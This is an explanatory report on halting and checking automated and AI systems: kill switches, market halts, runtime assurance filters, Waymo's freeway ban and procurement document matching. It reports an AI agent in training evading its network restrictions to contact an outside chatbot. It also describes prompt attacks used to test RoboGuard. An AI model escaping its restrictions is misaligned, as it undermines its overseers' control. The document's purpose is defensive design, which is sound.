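Suppose an unnecessary halt would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business. At a loss of $10.2 million a minute, investigating for another five minutes would have risked $51 million, so a 10% chance of a real fault would have justified disconnecting. For the pump maker, an agent that orders $18,000 of valves every minute could place $90,000 of orders in five minutes. If a halt costs $500 in delayed purchases and the valves can't be returned, even a 1% chance that the orders are wrong justifies halting.

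The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body overseeing US brokers, has begun to apply this thinking to AI agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It also notes that securities laws apply to generative AI as to any other technology, so a broker that trades through an agent must still comply with Rule 15c3-5. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are exploring agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders.

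That 2026 edition mostly gives firms questions to consider, such as where to put a person in the process and how to track an agent's actions. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the next edition, from December 2026, goes further by suggesting that firms give agents narrow access that excludes trading, payment and account-modification systems, keep detailed logs, and make clear who has the authority to shut an agent down. Knight's staff had no clear instructions about who had the authority to order a shutdown.

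Keeping agents out of payment systems is safer than any limit, but then a purchasing agent can only prepare orders that someone else must pay for. This restriction may suit a broker handling customers' savings better than a factory buying parts. One reason for such caution, according to FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, is that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than supervisors usually assume.

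### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the kill switch it has built for the AI models it runs in research. The switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails, which is the safer default because an attacker or a fault that disables the switch can't leave the models running.

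OpenAI can halt AI models in development within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The halt works in the shared system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores the results of permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

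The 35 seconds covers only t_stop in the formula for losses. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. An agent placing one mistaken $18,000 order every ten minutes would place about 15 in that time, worth $270,000, and probably none of them in the final 35 seconds.

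In August, OpenAI had already announced a rule that should shorten the decision to pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were to pause the job immediately. The September job seems to have run well past that deadline. Still, the rule has the right default because staff must pause the job when they are uncertain, whereas Knight's router stayed connected while staff were uncertain.

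If an agent gets stuck in a loop and places one $18,000 order a second, even a halt that takes 35 seconds would let through 35 orders, worth $630,000 in total. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, not the agents that customers use for shopping, and stopping a model's output doesn't recall an order that has already reached a supplier. A purchasing agent therefore needs a spending limit that takes effect before anyone triggers a halt.

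### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges can stop trading even if every broker's controls have failed. US exchanges introduced their current system of price bands after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. For most large companies, trades normally can't take place more than 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes so that people can check whether the move is real.

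A band wouldn't have stopped most of Knight's trades, because a faulty program can buy at normal prices. Knight had a price limit of its own, 9.5% from the best available price, and it failed for the same reason. (It also didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212.)

Pausing trading in some securities can make others harder to price. On 24 August 2015, US markets paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares. Traders price such a fund from the shares it holds. With many of those shares paused, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings.

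A market-wide halt stops all share trading. In the US, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 triggers a 15-minute halt, unless it happens late in the day, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Halts are meant to give people time to find information and raise money. However, traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being locked in, which pushes prices down to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

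The evidence on market-wide halts is mixed. China introduced them in January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, when it closed after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the system. The halts may not have caused the falls, since Chinese shares were already under pressure, but the thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to hurry.

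In the US, the 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members were partly judging their own system, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without halts. A much shorter pause also seems to have helped in the flash crash. Trading in a major stock-index futures contract stopped automatically for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. How far apart the thresholds are and how long the pause lasts probably matter more than whether a market has halts at all.

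### Cancelling clearly erroneous trades

If a bad trade goes through anyway, either side normally has 30 minutes to ask the exchange to cancel it. Exchange officials compare the trade's price with a reference price, such as that of the last normal trade. After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the collapse. Anyone who had bought shares at such a price and already resold them still had to deliver those shares, even though the purchase had been cancelled.

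Knight got little help from these rules. Because so many stocks were affected, a trade qualified for cancellation only if its price was at least 30% off, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. The test is whether the price was obviously wrong, not whether the buyer meant to trade, because the seller can't know what the buyer meant. Under the same test, a duplicate order for 400 valves at the correct price of $45 each would not qualify for cancellation.

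### Adapting these controls to purchasing

Spending-rate limits carry over best, because they slow the spending even when nobody is there to stop it. Suppose the pump maker's office is empty for 12 hours overnight. A limit of $20,000 an hour would let a faulty agent place one $18,000 order each hour and spend $216,000 by morning. A limit of $20,000 in any 24 hours would allow only one such order. The company should therefore base the limit's period on how long the agent runs unwatched.

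Price bands carry over less well. A 5% band around $45 would accept valves at $42.75 to $47.25. The lower limit is useful too, because a very low price may indicate a counterfeit. But a share has a new price every few seconds, while the pump maker may have last bought these valves eight months ago. It would need fresh quotes from several suppliers to know whether $48 is an error or an ordinary increase. A treasury agent, which manages a company's cash, can use bands more easily when it buys foreign currency, because a euro is the same whoever sells it and banks quote its price all day.

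An automatic pause on an AI agent should last until a person has found out what went wrong. A 15-minute market halt can end by itself because thousands of traders use the time to reconsider, but an agent stuck in a loop is likely to resume the loop after 15 minutes. The pump maker could pause its agent after, say, two orders for the same part in an hour.

The purchasing agent also has no equivalent of the exchange. US shares trade on many venues, but these follow shared rules and can all halt together. No organisation can halt sales by every valve supplier, and although a bank or card network could cut off an agent's payments, the supplier might still have a binding order. Knight could sell its unwanted shares to other investors because shares in a company are interchangeable. A supplier may refuse to take back 400 valves made to the pump maker's specification, and the company could then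 lose far more of their value than the 7% Knight lost on its shares.

### Stopping halfway

A halt can itself cause damage if it interrupts actions that depend on each other. Traders often buy one share and sell a similar one, so that a general fall in the market costs them little. If a kill switch operates after the purchase but before the sale, the firm is fully exposed to any general fall. At Knight, disconnecting the router could have stopped new trades, but the firm would still have held whatever it had already bought.

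The same thing can happen to the valve order. If the agent stops after paying the $18,000 but before booking the truck, the valves sit at the supplier's warehouse and may miss the delivery date. If it stops after booking the truck but before ordering the valves, the company may owe $900 for a truck with nothing to carry. (Stopping a moving machine halfway can be dangerous as well as expensive.)

One remedy is to start with the steps that are easy to undo. The agent could reserve a truck with free cancellation, then order the valves, and pay last. The company could also give the kill switch two settings. One would stop everything, and the other would block new commitments but allow a short list of actions that reduce exposure, such as cancelling the truck.

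If the agent caused the halt, it may be faulty or under an attacker's control, so a person or a simple program should carry out those closing actions instead, using the bank's and the suppliers' records of which steps had finished.

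## Operating limits and safe stops for machines

A spending limit that lets one bad order through is still mostly effective, because the pump maker can survive losing $18,000. A limit on a machine has to take effect early enough for the machine to stop, because a single failure may cause an injury that no refund can undo.

### Stopping distance

Suppose the valves have arrived and an AI agent sends a driverless vehicle to carry the pallets from the loading dock to the shelves. The vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, a little faster than a brisk walk. It takes half a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, and then loses 2 m/s of speed every second. Its stopping distance is

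**d = v × t + v² ÷ 2a**

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. The vehicle covers 2 × 0.5 = 1 m before the brakes act and 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 m while braking, so it stops in 2 m.

If the vehicle first has to ask a remote approver, and the answer takes one second, it travels another 2 m and needs 4 m in total to stop. It would then hit a worker who stepped out 3 m ahead, whom it would have avoided by braking without asking. A person who has to look at a screen and work out what is happening would probably take longer than one second. A halt that took 35 seconds, like the one OpenAI built for its research models, would let the vehicle travel 70 m before it began to brake.

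Braking therefore has to be controlled on board the vehicle, without depending on a person or a network connection. Human approval should come earlier, when there is time for it. A warehouse manager can approve the route, load and top speed before the vehicle moves, and decide when it may start again after a stop. The top speed deserves the most attention because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 1 m/s, the same vehicle stops in 0.75 m.

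### Interlocks and trips

The UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes interlocks from trips in its guidance on industrial control systems. An interlock blocks an action that could create a danger, such as a warehouse vehicle entering the loading bay while people are unloading a truck. A trip brings a machine back to a safe state once it has passed a set limit. The loading bay interlock releases by itself when the people leave, but HSE advises against letting a trip reset itself without good justification.

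The pump maker might need a trip on the rig where it tests finished pumps. Suppose the rig runs each pump at up to 10 bar of pressure. The main controller, which could be an AI system, sets the motor's speed. A second pressure sensor feeds a small separate computer, which cuts power to the motor at 12 bar. Engineers call this sensor, the separate computer and the power cutoff a safety instrumented system. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, divides such a system into the sensors, a "logic solver" that makes the decision, and the devices that carry it out, such as valves and motor switches.

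The rig needs the second sensor because the main controller may have caused the danger. If the controller's sensor sticks at 8 bar, the controller may keep speeding up the motor to reach 10 bar. A trip that relied on the same sensor would also read 8 bar and do nothing. According to Lundteigen, independent systems must have their own sensors, logic and final devices, although plants sometimes share a shutdown valve for practical reasons. HSE asks its inspectors to look for independence between control and safety functions "wherever reasonably practicable".

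Keeping the safety system separate from the controller is especially useful when the controller is an AI model, because the model changes much more often. Lundteigen puts the working life of a safety system at 15 to 30 years, with some upgrades. A company might replace its AI model several times in one year, and if the two weren't separate, it would be a nuisance to test the trip from scratch each time.

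Some operations don't allow a clean separation between normal controls and safety systems. In railway signalling, a failure of the normal controls can be immediately dangerous, so engineers build the whole control system to the safety standard. An AI controller in that position would have to meet the standard itself, which is much harder than working behind a separate safety trip.

### Safety integrity levels

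Even a separate trip can fail, so the international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how often they may fail. A "demand" is an event that requires the safety function to respond, such as the pressure passing 12 bar.

| Level | Allowed probability of failure on demand | Allowed dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
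| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to functions with no more than about one demand a year. Suppose the rig's pressure passes 12 bar once a year and the trip fails on 1 demand in 200, a rate within SIL 2. The pump maker should then expect one uncontrolled overpressure every 200 years.

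Now suppose an AI agent takes over the rig and tries more extreme test settings, which push the pressure past 12 bar once a month. The trip is as reliable as before, but it now gets 12 demands a year, so the expected rate of uncontrolled events is 12 ÷ 200 = 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years. HSE warns about this effect and advises companies to design ordinary controls so that their failures don't place unexpected demands on the protection. The pump maker should therefore count how often the agent sets off the trip, even if the trip has worked every time.

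The warehouse vehicle may meet people many times a day, so the hourly column applies to its braking system. A fleet of 50 vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, runs 200,000 hours a year in total. At the weakest rate that SIL 2 allows, one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet would have one about every five years. A dangerous failure means that the protection has stopped working on one vehicle, and that vehicle might injure someone before anybody notices the fault.

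HSE also typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10, and that exceptional care with training and alarms may improve this to 1 in 100. A human approver alone therefore provides, at best, the lowest level of reliability in the table.

A higher level isn't always better. Lundteigen notes that a SIL 4 system costs more and may stop production more often, so process plants usually combine several layers at SIL 1 or 2. Two layers that each fail on 1 demand in 20 would both fail on 1 in 400 if their failures were independent. But layers often share a power supply or a maintenance crew, so their failures can be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance of a double failure rises to about 1 in 138, using the earlier formula for two checkers.

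### Runtime assurance

The rig can trip at a fixed 12 bar, but a moving vehicle's limit has to depend on its speed, because an obstacle 3 m away is harmless at 1 m/s and unavoidable at 4 m/s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes a more flexible safeguard, a filter between the main controller and the machine. The filter lets engineers use a capable controller that nobody has fully verified. This is useful because, according to the tutorial, methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or even decades after the controllers.

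For the warehouse vehicle, the filter would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. **Proposal.** The main controller, perhaps an AI model, proposes a command such as "continue at 2 m/s".
2. **Prediction.** A simple monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed, and calculates where the vehicle would be after following the command for one short step.
3. **Test.** The monitor checks whether the vehicle could still stop safely from that new position.
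4. **Action.** If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a backup controller that engineers have verified takes over and brakes.

The test checks one step ahead because a vehicle can be in a safe position and already be unable to avoid a collision. Suppose the monitor runs every tenth of a second, and a vehicle moving at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop. If a pallet is 2.1 m ahead, the vehicle can still stop in time. But by the next check the pallet would be only 1.9 m away, so the backup has to brake now.

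This resembles the software check on a payment, which can keep the money where it is just by refusing. But a moving vehicle keeps moving when the filter refuses a command, so the filter must always have a safe command of its own to send instead.

Switching to a backup controller is called a Simplex intervention. The tutorial also describes a gentler method, the active set invariance filter, which changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. A vehicle with this filter might slow from 2 m/s to 1 m/s to pass a pallet, whereas a Simplex intervention would stop the vehicle.

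### The safe-set condition

The gentler filter needs a rule for how much to change a command. Engineers first define a function h of the machine's state, which is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The states where h is at least zero form the safe set. A machine that starts in this set will stay there if every command satisfies

**dh/dt ≥ −αh**

h may fall no faster than α times its current value, where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and the machine may approach quickly. The permitted rate shrinks with h and reaches zero at the boundary. If the machine lets h fall at the maximum permitted rate, h follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never goes below it.

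For the vehicle, let h be the distance to a pallet minus a 1 m margin, and let α be 0.5 per second. Driving straight at the pallet reduces h by the vehicle's speed v each second, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5h. At 5 m from the pallet, h is 4 m and the vehicle may travel at up to 2 m/s. The limit falls to 1 m/s at 3 m and 0.5 m/s at 2 m.

The filter then sends the permitted command closest to the one the controller wanted:

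**u_act = the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² while dh/dt ≥ −αh**

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses the names u_des for the desired command and u_act for the command that reaches the machine. To work out how a command would change h, the filter needs a model of the machine's motion. The docking paper's model has the form

**dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u**

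where x is the state, f describes how the machine moves without any command, and g describes the effect of a command.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of this model. The vehicle above never has to brake harder than α × v = 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s², which is well within its limit. With α set to 2, the rule would permit 2 m/s until h fell to 1, and then require braking at 4 m/s², twice what the vehicle can manage. An oily floor could also leave the vehicle unable to brake hard enough, even with α at 0.5.

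If a worker is also walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, h falls by v + 1.5 each second. At h = 4, the vehicle may then travel at only 0.5 m/s, whereas a monitor that assumed the worker was standing still would allow 2 m/s. At h = 3 the vehicle has to stop, and below that it would have to back away, because even a stationary vehicle breaks the condition.

Sensors matter as much as the model, because the software can calculate h only for obstacles it has detected. It can't account for a worker hidden behind a shelf until they step out. A working sensor can also measure the wrong thing. In HSE's example, the blades fall off a stirrer in a chemical tank, but a sensor on the shaft still shows the normal speed. HSE recommends measuring torque instead, because it drops when the blades are no longer pushing against the liquid.

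### Robots that take plans from a language model

When a language model controls a robot, it usually chooses the tasks and route and leaves the motors to ordinary software, so a monitor can check the plan before anything moves. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested such a monitor, RoboGuard, in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. A separate language model turns general safety rules into precise constraints for the robot's surroundings. In a warehouse, "stay away from people at work" might become a ban on entering two particular aisles. Software based on formal logic then compares the plan with the constraints and changes the plan where they conflict.

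The researchers attacked the robot's main model with prompts written to make it propose harmful plans, in simulation and on real robots. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robots carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%, without hurting performance on safe plans.

That is a large improvement. A failure rate of 2.5% would fall within SIL 1 if it were a probability of failure on demand, but the figure comes from attacks the researchers chose, and the standard also covers faults in sensors, wiring and brakes. RoboGuard also relies on a language model to write the constraints. If that model overlooks an aisle, the logic software will correctly enforce an incomplete list. A robot with this kind of monitor still needs a separate system that brakes when somebody walks in front of it.

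### Waymo and California's freeways

All of these safeguards keep a machine within chosen limits. For driverless cars, regulators choose some of the limits by approving only certain roads and conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. A regulator can later narrow this domain without banning the cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, from driving on freeways starting 11 November 2026. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

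*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Another Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and the restrictions and corrections that followed hadn't solved the problem. California's freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

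Waymo replied that the incidents at the Route 101 closure involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also paused freeway driving outside California. It had offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

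Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Even if Waymo's own figure is exactly right, it doesn't contradict the DMV, because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash, however close it came to the workers. Closures also make up a small part of all driving, so a poor record there would barely affect the average.

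The DMV barred the cars from freeways, which a car can avoid using its map, without recognising traffic cones. A narrower ban on construction zones alone would have depended on the cars' ability to stay out of them, and they had just failed to do so. Waymo's cars continued to operate on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

The pump maker could restrict its warehouse vehicle in the same way, using areas that the vehicle can identify from a stored map.

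| Area | Top speed | Stopping distance | Condition for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced storage aisles | 2 m/s | 2 m | The gates are shut |
| Aisles shared with workers | 1 m/s | 0.75 m | The obstacle sensor has passed its self-test |
| Loading dock | 0.5 m/s | 0.31 m | Nobody is unloading a truck |

If the vehicle had several near misses on the dock, the company could ban it from the dock but still allow it in the aisles. But such a rule mainly prevents repeat incidents. California's ban took effect six days after the cars entered the closure, so only the cars themselves could have protected the workers that day.

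### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The most direct official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment, such as a dam or a production line. The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it would suit a pump factory.

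The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because their output can be unreliable or made up. The agencies place language models mostly in business systems, where the pump maker's purchasing agent would run. The models they describe closer to the machinery are mostly predictive models with narrower jobs, such as detecting early signs of a fault.

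The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI systems may respond too slowly. People are even slower, so this advice makes sense for changing the rig's pressure setting but not for braking a vehicle. The agencies acknowledge part of this difficulty, warning that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice.

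The agencies want equipment to revert to ordinary automation or manual control when an AI system fails or its output falls below a set threshold. This works only if somebody can still operate the equipment manually, and the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. The pump maker could have its technicians run the test rig without the AI system one day a month.

NIST is planning more detailed US guidance. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines the planned profile. Its examples include robots and vehicles with "redundant safety systems, and deterministic fail-safe controllers", which is close to the separation described above. The profile is still a concept note with no specific requirements. In September, NIST also released a draft revision of its general guide to operational technology security, but the list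 of changes in the announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

### When stopping is dangerous

A vehicle in a warehouse can usually stop safely where it is, but many machines can't. Lundteigen lists different safe states for different equipment. An oil and gas facility should normally shut down, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying to an airport and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running. Some chemical plants must keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could make it run out of control.

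Some safety systems need power to work. HSE explains that a heat-producing reaction may need cooling and stirring throughout, so losing either can create the danger. Cutting the electricity would increase that danger. The plant needs backup power for its pumps and stirrers that is as reliable as the safety function that depends on it.

Runtime assurance works well when the backup controller is much simpler than the main one, such as a controller that only applies full braking. That simplicity is one of the method's main attractions, but it is harder to achieve in a driverless car, which may cause a crash behind it if it stops in a freeway lane. The backup has to find the hard shoulder, check for other traffic and steer there, which requires many of the abilities that engineers didn't trust in the main controller.

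Stopping for no reason can also do harm. Lundteigen's example is an airbag that inflates during normal driving, which can make the driver lose control. Fail-safe devices cause more unplanned stops because they enter their safe state whenever they lose power or a signal. For example, a spring may close a valve when the power fails. If no single state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that is safe in the most critical situation. Frequent false stops also give staff a reason to bypass the system when they are under pressure to keep production moving.

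Stopping even the warehouse vehicle carries some risk. Braking at 2 m/s² pushes the pallet forward with about a fifth of its weight (2 ÷ 9.8), which could make a badly secured load slide off. A robot arm that loses power may drop whatever it is holding unless its brakes lock automatically. A remote kill switch that halts every vehicle where it stands could leave one blocking a fire exit. The switch should instead order each machine to carry out its own safe stop, and cut the power only if the machine doesn't respond.

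## Checking goods, deliveries and shipping documents

A driverless vehicle can carry a pallet safely to its shelf without anyone knowing whether it holds 400 valves, 380 valves or a load of scrap. The bank's records and a public ledger don't settle this, because they show only that money moved. An entry of "400 received" in the pump maker's stock system is no more reliable than the person or program that made it.

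Companies that buy and ship goods compare records from several people who are unlikely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie. An AI agent can weaken this check, even if it is honest, by writing more than one of the records.

### Matching the order, the receipt and the invoice

Before paying a supplier, an accounts department often carries out a three-way match. Averkamp, in *What is the three-way match?*, lists the documents it compares: the supplier's invoice, the buyer's purchase order and the buyer's receiving report. If they differ, the software pays for the smallest of the three quantities at the price on the order:

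**payment = order price × smallest of (quantity ordered, quantity received, quantity invoiced)**

Suppose the pump maker orders 400 valves at $45 each and the supplier invoices it for all 400, but workers at the loading dock count only 380. The company pays 380 × $45 = $17,100. It withholds the remaining $900 until the supplier sends the missing 20 valves or corrects the invoice.

| What happened | Ordered | Received | Invoiced | Paid | Held |
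|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 valves are missing | 400 at $45 | 380 | 400 at $45 | $17,100 | $900 |
| The supplier sent 20 extra | 400 at $45 | 420 | 420 at $45 | $18,000 | $900 |
| The supplier raised the price | 400 at $45 | 400 | 400 at $47 | $18,000 | $800 |
| The agent ordered twice after a timeout | 800 at $45 | 800 | 800 at $45 | $36,000 | $0 |

In the last case, the documents all match, so the company pays for 400 valves it doesn't need. A match can show that the supplier delivered and billed what the agent ordered, but not that the agent should have ordered it. The execution check has to stop a duplicate before the order goes out.

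The comparison needs only arithmetic, so there is no reason to give it to a language model. A model may be useful for reading invoices in different layouts. If it misreads a quantity of 400 as 4,000, the formula still limits the payment to the valves the company both ordered and received.

The match gives the pump maker much less leverage if the pump maker pays in advance. In an AP2 purchase, the supplier starts the payment at checkout. The dock workers would still find the shortage, but the pump maker would have to ask for its $900 back instead of withholding it.

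### Tolerances and small invoices

Invoices often differ slightly from orders because of rounding or a small delivery charge, and investigating a $3 difference costs more than $3. Companies therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept without asking anyone. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a guide to its accounting software, describes a fictional business that sets a 10% tolerance on price totals. Most of its purchases need only a two-way match between order and invoice, but the bookkeeper can also require a receipt for chosen items.

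A 10% tolerance would let the valve supplier charge up to $19,800. With $900 for the truck, the total would be $20,700, over the pump maker's $20,000 budget. A 5% tolerance on quantity would also let the shortfall in the earlier example pass the check, because 380 valves are exactly 5% fewer than 400. The pump maker could prevent both problems by accepting a difference only if it is below both 10% and $50.

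A supplier that knows the tolerance can also exploit it repeatedly. Overcharging by 9% on each of 20 such orders would bring in $32,400. As with orders split to stay below an approval limit, the software should add up the differences for each supplier.

Some buyers skip the receipt for small purchases. Under Clemson University's *Procurement Policies and Procedures*, an invoice of $2,500 or less that matches the order can go through without one. The university notifies the person who placed the order and pays unless that person objects within five days. This is sensible when that person is waiting for a box of lab gloves and would complain if it didn't arrive. An AI purchasing agent may not know that anything is missing. It could also split the valve order into eight lots of 50, each invoiced at $2,250, and the company would then pay $18,000 without anyone confirming that any valves had arrived.

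### Who counts the valves

The order and the receiving report both come from the buyer, so the buyer has to have different people produce them, which is another case of segregation of duties. If the purchasing agent can also record receipts, it may enter 400 because it ordered 400, or because the carrier's tracking page shows "delivered". Two of the three documents would then rest on the agent's assumption, and the third would come from a supplier that wants to be paid in full.

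A dock worker should therefore count the valves, preferably without seeing how many the agent ordered. Warehouses call this blind receiving. A worker whose screen already shows "400" may press "confirm" without counting.

A scale can provide another count. If each valve weighs 1.2 kg, 400 valves weigh 480 kg and 380 weigh 456 kg. An ordinary pallet scale can detect that difference. The scale should send its reading directly to the stock system, so the agent can't alter or misreport it.

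The carrier's own record, called proof of delivery, usually includes a signature, a time and perhaps a photograph or location. It can help establish when the valves reached the building. But the driver normally hands over a wrapped pallet without counting what is inside, and the carrier has an interest in showing that it did its job. Image generators can also produce a convincing fake photograph of a pallet at the door. The pump maker shouldn't let its agent accept proof of delivery in place of the receiving report.

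Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the valves work. Oracle's *Understanding the Matching Process* describes a four-way match, which adds an inspection record to the other three documents. An engineer might pressure-test a random sample of the valves. If 20 of the 400 are defective, a sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one defective valve, and a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance.

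### The bill of lading

Buying from a supplier overseas is harder because the valves may spend weeks at sea before anyone at the pump maker can count them. The supplier doesn't want to give up the goods before being paid, and the pump maker doesn't want to pay for goods that may not exist. A bill of lading, which the shipping company issues when it takes the cargo, helps with both problems. It has three functions, as Identigate's *Why Electronic Bill of Lading Adoption Is Stuck at 11%* (2026) explains:

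- **Receipt.** It records what the carrier took on board and its apparent condition. For a sealed container, the entry may be "said to contain 400 valves", because the carrier hasn't looked inside.
- **Evidence of the contract.** It records the terms on which the carrier agreed to transport the valves, including the destination.
- **Document of title.** If the bill is negotiable, the person who holds it can claim the goods or sell them by passing the bill on.

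The third function controls who can collect the valves. The supplier keeps the bill until it receives payment or a bank's promise of payment. The pump maker then obtains the bill and surrenders it at the port, and the carrier releases the container. A domestic truck delivery normally uses a simpler document that names the recipient, so the driver doesn't have to collect an original before unloading.

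The paper system has well-known gaps. Carriers traditionally issue three originals of the bill, and any one of them is enough to collect the cargo. Ships also often arrive before the bill does. The carrier may then release the goods in exchange for a letter of indemnity, in which the recipient promises to cover the carrier's losses if someone else turns out to hold the bill. This avoids delays at the port, but the bill no longer controls who gets the goods, and the carrier relies on the recipient's promise instead. An AI agent might treat the letter as a routine form, although signing it could cost the pump maker more than the valves are worth. A person should always approve the letter first.

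### Paying through a letter of credit

A letter of credit adds a bank's promise to pay. The standard rules, called UCP 600, come from the International Chamber of Commerce and have no connection with the Universal Commerce Protocol. ICC (2006) made them apply to any letter of credit whose text adopts them. For the valves, the process would work like this:

1. The pump maker and the supplier agree to use a letter of credit in their sales contract.
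2. The pump maker asks its own bank, the issuing bank, to promise the supplier $18,000 in return for certain documents. These might be an invoice, a bill of lading dated before the shipping deadline, and an inspection certificate.
3. The issuing bank sends the letter to the supplier through a bank in the supplier's country.
4. The supplier ships the valves, receives the bill of lading from the carrier, and presents all the documents to the bank.
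5. The bank has up to five banking days to compare the documents with the letter's requirements.
6. If they comply, the bank pays the supplier, and the pump maker reimburses the issuing bank.
7. The issuing bank gives the pump maker the bill of lading, which the company uses to collect the valves.

Toth (2006) identifies four separate relationships in such a transaction: between buyer and seller, buyer and issuing bank, issuing bank and seller, and the banks themselves. This separation makes the bank's promise valuable to the supplier. The pump maker can't use a quarrel over an earlier order to make its bank withhold the money, because that quarrel belongs to the sales contract and the bank's promise doesn't depend on it.

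The bank also doesn't check the valves. Under the ICC's rules, "Banks deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". A bank clerk can check whether the bill of lading shows 400 valves and the right date, but can't judge whether a valve will withstand 12 bar. A supplier would have little use for a promise to pay that depended on the clerk's opinion of the valves.

### When the documents are false

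Suppose a dishonest supplier fills the container with scrap metal of the right weight. The carrier doesn't open it and issues a genuine bill of lading for "400 valves". The supplier adds a false invoice and a forged inspection certificate. If the documents appear to comply, the bank pays $18,000 and the pump maker has to reimburse it. HandyBulk's *Bills of Lading and Banks’ Duties Under Documentary Credits* points out that honest sellers can lose too. A supplier may send perfect valves and still not be paid if its documents don't meet the letter's terms.

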